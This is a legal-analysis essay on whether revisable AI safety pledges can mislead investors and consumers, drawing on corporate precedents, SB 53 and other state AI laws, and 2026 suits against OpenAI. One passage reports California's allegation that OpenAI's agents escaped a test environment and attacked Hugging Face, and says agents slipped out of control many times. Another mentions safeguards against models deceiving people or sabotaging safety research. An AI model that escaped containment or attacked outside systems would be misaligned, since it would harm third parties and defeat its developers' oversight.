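Investors have also sued over promises of physical safety. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. BP later told investors that it was making progress on safety and that a new management system governed how it ran every project and site. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which belonged to a contractor, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Investors alleged that the new system did not cover contractors' rigs.

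A federal judge in Houston dismissed much of the BP investors' complaint but let them pursue the claim about the scope of BP's system. BP had described the system as covering its operations in general, without mentioning that it excluded some of the company's most dangerous work. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it wrote that its framework covers "every model we train" but exempted models used only internally.

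The investors who had bought shares before the spill still could not sue as a class. They sought to recover the full loss they suffered when the risk became reality. In 2015 the Fifth Circuit objected that this made sense only for people who would not have bought the shares if they had known the true risk, which the court could not assume of everyone. Investors in an AI developer would face the same difficulty if they sought damages for a whole fall in the share price after a disaster, because some of them would have bought the shares even if they had known how easily the developer could revise its pledge.

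BP won another case over a promise rather than a description. Its Alaskan subsidiary had agreed, in a contract that investors could read, to operate the Prudhoe Bay oil field as a prudent operator would. After pipelines leaked in 2006, investors claimed that this agreement had misled them. In *Reese v. BP Exploration (Alaska)* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the promise was not a statement that the company was already operating prudently. By the same reasoning, "We will not train a more capable model until these safeguards are in place" would not by itself be a statement about how well work on the safeguards is going.

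Vale, a Brazilian mining company, made claims about its precautions that were easier to check. In its sustainability reports and other documents, it told investors that it followed the "strictest international practices" in assessing its dams, and that all of them were certified as stable. In January 2019, its dam at Brumadinho collapsed, killing 270 people. The SEC sued in 2022, alleging that Vale had known the dam fell short of international standards and had obtained its stability certificates by manipulating the audits. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million, without admitting or denying the allegations.

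On its own, the phrase about strict practices might have been treated as puffery. But the certificates were a definite fact about the dams, and they gave the general phrase something to refer to. A developer that announces that all its models have passed the tests in its safety framework is making a similar claim to the one about certificates, and investors could challenge it if the tests were rigged or incomplete.

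### Assumptions, changes and customers' losses

Silence counted against companies when they knew a present fact that would have changed the impression they gave. Facebook knew it would override some users' settings, and TotalEnergies knew it was following its own scenario. By the investors' account, BP knew its safety system did not cover every rig. The power to revise a pledge is also a present fact, as is a board's decision to use it, but how a board might vote in three years is not.

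None of these cases establishes that a company misleads people merely by failing to emphasize that it may change its mind. Gateway's case is the closest, but the company broke the terms of its own revision clause. The Santos decision weighs against that conclusion, at least for investors who read long documents about a distant goal. A critic of the sample pledge would do better to rely on TotalEnergies, where customers saw a short statement on a sales page while the qualifying information was elsewhere.

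The two climate cases differ in several ways, so the audience alone may not explain their different outcomes. Santos had stated its uncertainty in the documents, and the judge accepted the basis for its targets. TotalEnergies lost because of what its advertising left out, and the court did not decide whether its scenario was realistic. A developer could learn from both cases by putting the condition where customers will see it and keeping a record of why it thought it could honor the pledge.

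The privacy cases are the hardest to apply to AI safety pledges. When Gateway promised not to rent out a phone number, each customer gained something definite, and the FTC could identify whose information the company had rented out and for how much. Oliver Habryka's analogy with private messages gets much of its force from the same feature. But if a developer keeps its promise not to train a dangerous model, the benefit is spread across everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot.

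The remedies are also hard to apply to AI safety pledges. Gateway could ask each customer for permission and share only the data of those who agreed, but a developer cannot train its next model only for the subscribers who agree. The developer could offer refunds or let people out of long contracts, but neither would restore the pause they had been promised.

A shared benefit was less of an obstacle in the Paris case. The court held that TotalEnergies' claims were about the company's activities as a whole, not about any special quality of its gas and electricity. It awarded compensation to the environmental groups for harm to the collective interests they defend, without requiring proof that a particular customer had lost money. In the United States, the FTC and state attorneys general also need not prove each customer's loss, but a subscriber who sued alone might have to show, for example,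 that the pledge persuaded them to pay more than they otherwise would have.

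## New AI statutes and the lawsuits over safety claims

Developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish one and follow it. Similar laws will take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. State attorneys general and nonprofits have also sued developers over safety, mostly under older laws.

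### What SB 53 requires

California's AI law applies its strictest rules to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more (Fortune, 2026). Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, such a company must write a framework for handling catastrophic risk, publish it "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, and comply with it. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

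The framework must describe how the developer approaches "revisiting and updating" it, including "any criteria that trigger updates". The sample pledge's revision clause, "We may revise this policy", probably falls short because it gives no procedure or criteria. But the law does not specify where in the framework the description must appear, so a developer could still put it on page 21.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models or about how they manage that risk. For large developers, the prohibition extends to statements about their compliance with their frameworks. It does not cover a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

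This exception requires both good faith and reasonableness. The FTC can find deception even if a company meant well, so a developer that sincerely published the sample pledge has a better defense under SB 53 than against the FTC. But placing the revision clause so far from the promise would also have to be reasonable. A developer that had already decided to drop the pledge could hardly claim good faith.

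Lawmakers added the exception while amending the bill and also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The attorney general enforces the law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). SB 53, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A promise not to train dangerous models would often concern such a risk, but a promise to protect teenagers' mental health probably would not.

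Because the prohibition is not limited to statements made to customers or investors, it could cover a pledge that misled a researcher choosing a job or an official deciding how to regulate AI, though the attorney general would have to bring the case. The prohibition may make developers warier of discussing catastrophic risk in interviews, but a large developer cannot avoid the subject altogether because it must publish a framework.

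### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has nearly the same rules on revision. Developers must review their frameworks every year and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days, according to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), an article by three partners at the law firm Cooley. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements in the confidential reports that developers must send to regulators.

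New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California allows 15 days. In both states, the public may have to wait a month to learn that a developer has dropped a pledge.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If the auditors compare a developer's conduct with its framework, they may notice when the developer has stopped following a pledge or rewritten it. That would help people who don't read changelogs, if the results reach them.

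### What a legal amendment procedure tells readers

A developer could argue that nobody should assume a pledge is permanent when SB 53 requires a yearly review and sets rules for amendments. It could add that its framework is a legal filing, not an advertisement. Both arguments are persuasive if the audience is lawyers, investors or safety researchers, who are likely to know about the law.

They are much weaker if the audience is ordinary customers, because few people who pay for a chatbot will have heard of the law. A developer that quotes its pledge on a sales page has also chosen to use it as advertising, even if the law required it to publish the framework. Moreover, SB 53 requires developers to review the whole framework but not to keep every promise in it open to change. A developer could promise never to delete a particular pledge and still review everything else each year.

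The law may even make pledges sound firmer than they are. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI's safety commitments as "now legally binding under California law". They are binding while their text stands, but a reader could easily miss that OpenAI can still amend it. SB 53 in effect adopts Evan Hubinger's view that a commitment lasts only as long as the policy does, but a reader who sees "legally binding" may think of Oliver Habryka's view that the company cannot take a commitment back.

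The required description of updates could also mislead people if a developer lists only new scientific evidence and serious incidents as reasons for an update, then deletes its main pledge because the safeguards cost too much. Ethicon's partial lists of risks misled people in a similar way.

### Silence about a planned change

SB 53 makes some silence harder to excuse, but only after a developer has decided to change its pledge. Suppose the law covers the developer of the sample pledge, whose board votes on September 4 to delete the promise, effective October 2. If the developer "makes" the modification on the day of the vote, it must publish the new text by October 4. If it makes the modification on the day the change takes effect, the deadline is November 1. Either way, it can stay silent for four weeks after the vote and still comply by publishing on October 2.

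The developer could argue that lawmakers considered a month's delay acceptable. But the 30-day rule governs when a developer must publish a document, and the prohibition on misleading statements has no grace period. If the chief executive told a conference on September 20 that the company manages catastrophic risk by refusing to train stronger models without the safeguards, the developer would find it very hard to use the good-faith exception. It is less clear whether leaving the old text on the website counts as making a statement.

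The duty to publish reasons also weakens the excuse that a prompt announcement would have been too burdensome, because the developer has to write the justification anyway and already has a place to publish it. Drafts of the justification could later show when the company's leaders decided on the change and whether their public reasons matched the ones they discussed privately.

None of this applies to the senior employee who proposed deleting the pledge in February, because the publication rule takes effect only when a modification is made. SB 53 thus avoids the problem of requiring companies to announce every internal doubt, but it leaves the public uninformed during the months when a pledge may be weakening.

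### The Midas Project and an ambiguous framework

In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law with its newly released coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

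OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI said it needed the extra safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

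Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. He thought OpenAI should have either admitted that it had not followed its plan or updated the plan before the release. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them first.

OpenAI is accused of breach, but its reply also bears on how pledges change, because a developer can narrow a pledge by reinterpreting it. If the safety report only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI changed nothing. But if the report materially changed the requirement, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a modified framework and a justification.

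The good-faith exception covers only misleading statements. A developer that honestly misreads its own framework may have a defense for saying that it complied, but the exception does not excuse the failure to comply.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as a low bar. He said a developer need only adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed", so even a harsh critic of OpenAI accepted that a developer may revise its plan. Nolan reported that California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

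### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, under the state's consumer-protection law and several other legal theories. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI falsely assured people that ChatGPT was safe. It cites the company's description of safety as "core to our mission" and its claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". It also alleges that OpenAI misrepresented how well it tests ChatGPT for safety and failed to warn users of dangers such as encouragement to self-harm.

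OpenAI's remark about its mission resembles the general statements that courts have dismissed as puffery. The claim about teenagers is more specific, and parents might well rely on it. Neither is a promise about what OpenAI will do.

Florida describes one broken safety pledge. It alleges that Altman promised a research team 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power to work on the risk of AI turning against people, but that the team got only 1 to 2 percent, mostly on the oldest hardware. OpenAI later dissolved the team. The state also alleges that OpenAI rushed testing of GPT-4o into one week, although the Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems. These allegations are part of the background to the deception claim, but Florida does not list the computing pledge among the statements it calls deceptive.

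The complaint's history of OpenAI includes a closer parallel to a pledge with unstated conditions. In 2015, OpenAI presented itself as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Florida quotes executives writing in 2017 that they "cannot say we are committed to the non-profit" and that "maybe we should just flip to a for-profit". In 2019, OpenAI created a company that could pay investors limited profits, and in 2025 it removed the limits.

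Proving a hidden readiness to drop a pledge would require private evidence of this sort. Some of it came from the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and became public during a lawsuit by Elon Musk, according to news reports that Florida cites. But the quotations are from two years after the original promise, so they are better evidence of a change of mind than of insincerity at the start. Florida does not argue that OpenAI concealed its power to change course, and it never mentions a revision clause.

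Florida offers little evidence of how the public understood OpenAI's safety assurances. It asserts that safety matters to people choosing a chatbot and that consumers in the state relied on the assurances, but it cites no survey of how those consumers interpreted them. A complaint need not contain all of a party's evidence, so Florida could still commission a survey. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment when Florida sued.

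On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of calling ChatGPT safe while it harms people.

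These allegations concern a product that people already use. News reports on the suits mention no claim about a revisable pledge and no survey of what customers believed. But some of the states want courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless developers can show that the models are aligned with human values. Such an order would resemble an if-then commitment that the developer could not amend on its own.

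OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also pointed to its parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August. The admission that no system is perfect is a sensible qualification, but it helps against a deception claim only if customers saw something similar before relying on the assurances.

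### California and the nonprofits

California's suit is closer to the subject of safety pledges because it concerns how OpenAI develops its models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

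California alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements when it repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

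If the allegations are true, OpenAI's assurances misdescribed what it was already doing, so California does not need to argue that people mistook a revisable promise for a fixed one. In the opening of its complaint, the state relies on the contrast between OpenAI's assurances and its conduct. It does not mention a power to revise there, or offer a survey or testimony about what people understood. Under the unfair competition law, the state would have to show that the statements were likely to deceive the public.

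The complaint's caption cites the unfair competition law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state may have preferred laws whose rules courts have already worked out, though the unfair competition law also covers conduct that other statutes prohibit.

OpenAI responded that it has improved safety since the summer, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). That response might persuade a judge that the public is less at risk now, but it does not address the allegation that the earlier assurances were misleading.

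Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business four days before California filed its own suit. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the plaintiffs open by largely agreeing with the companies' public statements. They quote warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could cause mass death, and comment that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent the harm they predict and that a court must stop them.

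In these opening pages, the plaintiffs cite the companies' frankness about the danger as a reason to stop them. They do not call any particular safety pledge misleading or discuss revision clauses. Their argument requires evidence that the danger exists and that the developers cannot control it, not evidence of what customers believed. The developers could reply that they did not hide the risk because they warned people about it, but that would answer only a claim of deception. The plaintiffs could still argue that creating the risk is unfair.

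### The FTC's proposed statement on AI

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would apply the law on deception to expectations AI companies have created, even if unstated. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency assumes that companies have told people, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to give users what they ask for as accurately as possible. A company may therefore deceive users if it secretly steers its model toward some other goal. The FTC's example is a company that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the company sees as historical injustices.

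Ordinary mistakes do not count as steering, but a company is not allowed to misrepresent how often they happen. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its real aims prominently enough to change what people expect. A single notice may not be enough if later marketing obscures it.

A critic of the sample pledge could use much of this reasoning. If a developer spends years advertising its caution, customers may expect that it will not abandon its main promise for commercial reasons, even if it never said that. A revision clause disclosed once and never mentioned again would do little to change that expectation. The FTC also proposes that complying with a state law would not excuse deception. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend a misleading advertisement by showing that it published its framework as SB 53 requires.

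The comparison is weaker in other respects. A company that steers its model is already acting against users' expectations, while a developer with a revision clause may never use the clause. A private decision to drop the pledge would be much more like hidden steering. Inside Privacy (2026) also explains that the FTC infers users' expectations partly from the product's purpose, since people use AI systems to get information and solve problems. Few people use a chatbot to benefit from its maker's promise to pause, so a critic would have to rely more on the developer's marketing.

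Arnold & Porter expects companies to object that the FTC has not clearly defined "accuracy", "objectivity" or "ideological objectives". They may also argue that the First Amendment protects the editorial judgments involved in designing a model, and that the FTC would be forcing them to describe their products in the government's terms. These objections matter less for a developer's pledge about its own conduct.

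The law firm also notes that companies may dispute the FTC's premise about what they have represented to users. That objection applies to a safety pledge, and a copy test could help settle it.

States may dispute the FTC's further claim that federal law can override state laws that require companies to deceive consumers. SB 53 seems less vulnerable to that claim than a law that affects a model's answers, because it mainly requires developers to disclose information.

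The public could comment on the proposal until July 31, and it was still a proposal when DiResta (2026) discussed it on August 19 in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. DiResta says the FTC has become reluctant to restrict AI tools but still pursues false claims about them. For example, the FTC withdrew an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because it no longer considered possible misuse by customers enough to make the tool illegal.

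The FTC did act against companies that claimed to target advertisements by listening to conversations through people's smart devices. The agency said they were actually reselling email lists.

### When disclosures contradict each other

The Cooley partners warn that state laws will give investors and regulators more documents to compare with a company's other statements. Pao and colleagues call this a "dual misrepresentation risk" because a company whose safety filings conflict with what it tells investors or customers may face claims under both the new AI laws and older deception laws.

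The main example is Cruise, the driverless-car company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it also had to report the accident to regulators. When investors sued, a federal court in Michigan compared the company's public account with the regulatory record. In March 2025 it ruled that the differences were enough for key claims to proceed, including the allegation that Cruise had the state of mind required for fraud.

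The court also ruled that investors could not sue over Cruise's description of its cars as "fully driverless", because it thought they would take the phrase to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. They could sue over "Level 4 autonomy", because an engineering standard defines the term and the court could check the cars against the definition. "Commitment" has no such standard meaning. But if a developer publishes a material modification to its framework under SB 53 and then tells investors it has "never materially changed" the framework, they can cite an obvious contradiction.

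The reasons a developer gives for changing a pledge may be just as useful. If it publicly justifies the change by citing careless rivals and tells investors about the cost of a pause, both explanations could be true, as they could for Anthropic's rewrite. But the difference would give a lawyer good reason to request internal documents showing which one mattered.

Internal reports could also become evidence. Connecticut has passed a law requiring large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of employees' anonymous reports about catastrophic risks. If a summary described safeguards as years behind schedule, executives would struggle to claim they had expected to keep a promise to wait for them.

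Plaintiffs in a consumer case can also cite what a company told investors. Public Citizen and the other groups suing the five developers cite Anthropic's amended registration statement, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

The Cruise case is a limited guide to safety pledges because it concerned a yes-or-no fact, whether the car stopped on impact. A developer can truthfully call a promise "our commitment" on a sales page and "subject to revision" in a prospectus for investors. A customer who reads only the sales page doesn't learn that the promise can change. The prospectus would prove that the developer knew how to state the condition plainly, but not that the customer had misunderstood the sales page.

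Pao and colleagues advise companies to check public statements for words like "all" and "every", use terms consistently, and record the factual basis for each claim before making it. They also suggest using plain, nontechnical language in public, because people are less likely to judge it by a legal or industry definition. A company could follow that advice with either a vague assurance about safety or a plainly worded clause saying it may revise its pledge.
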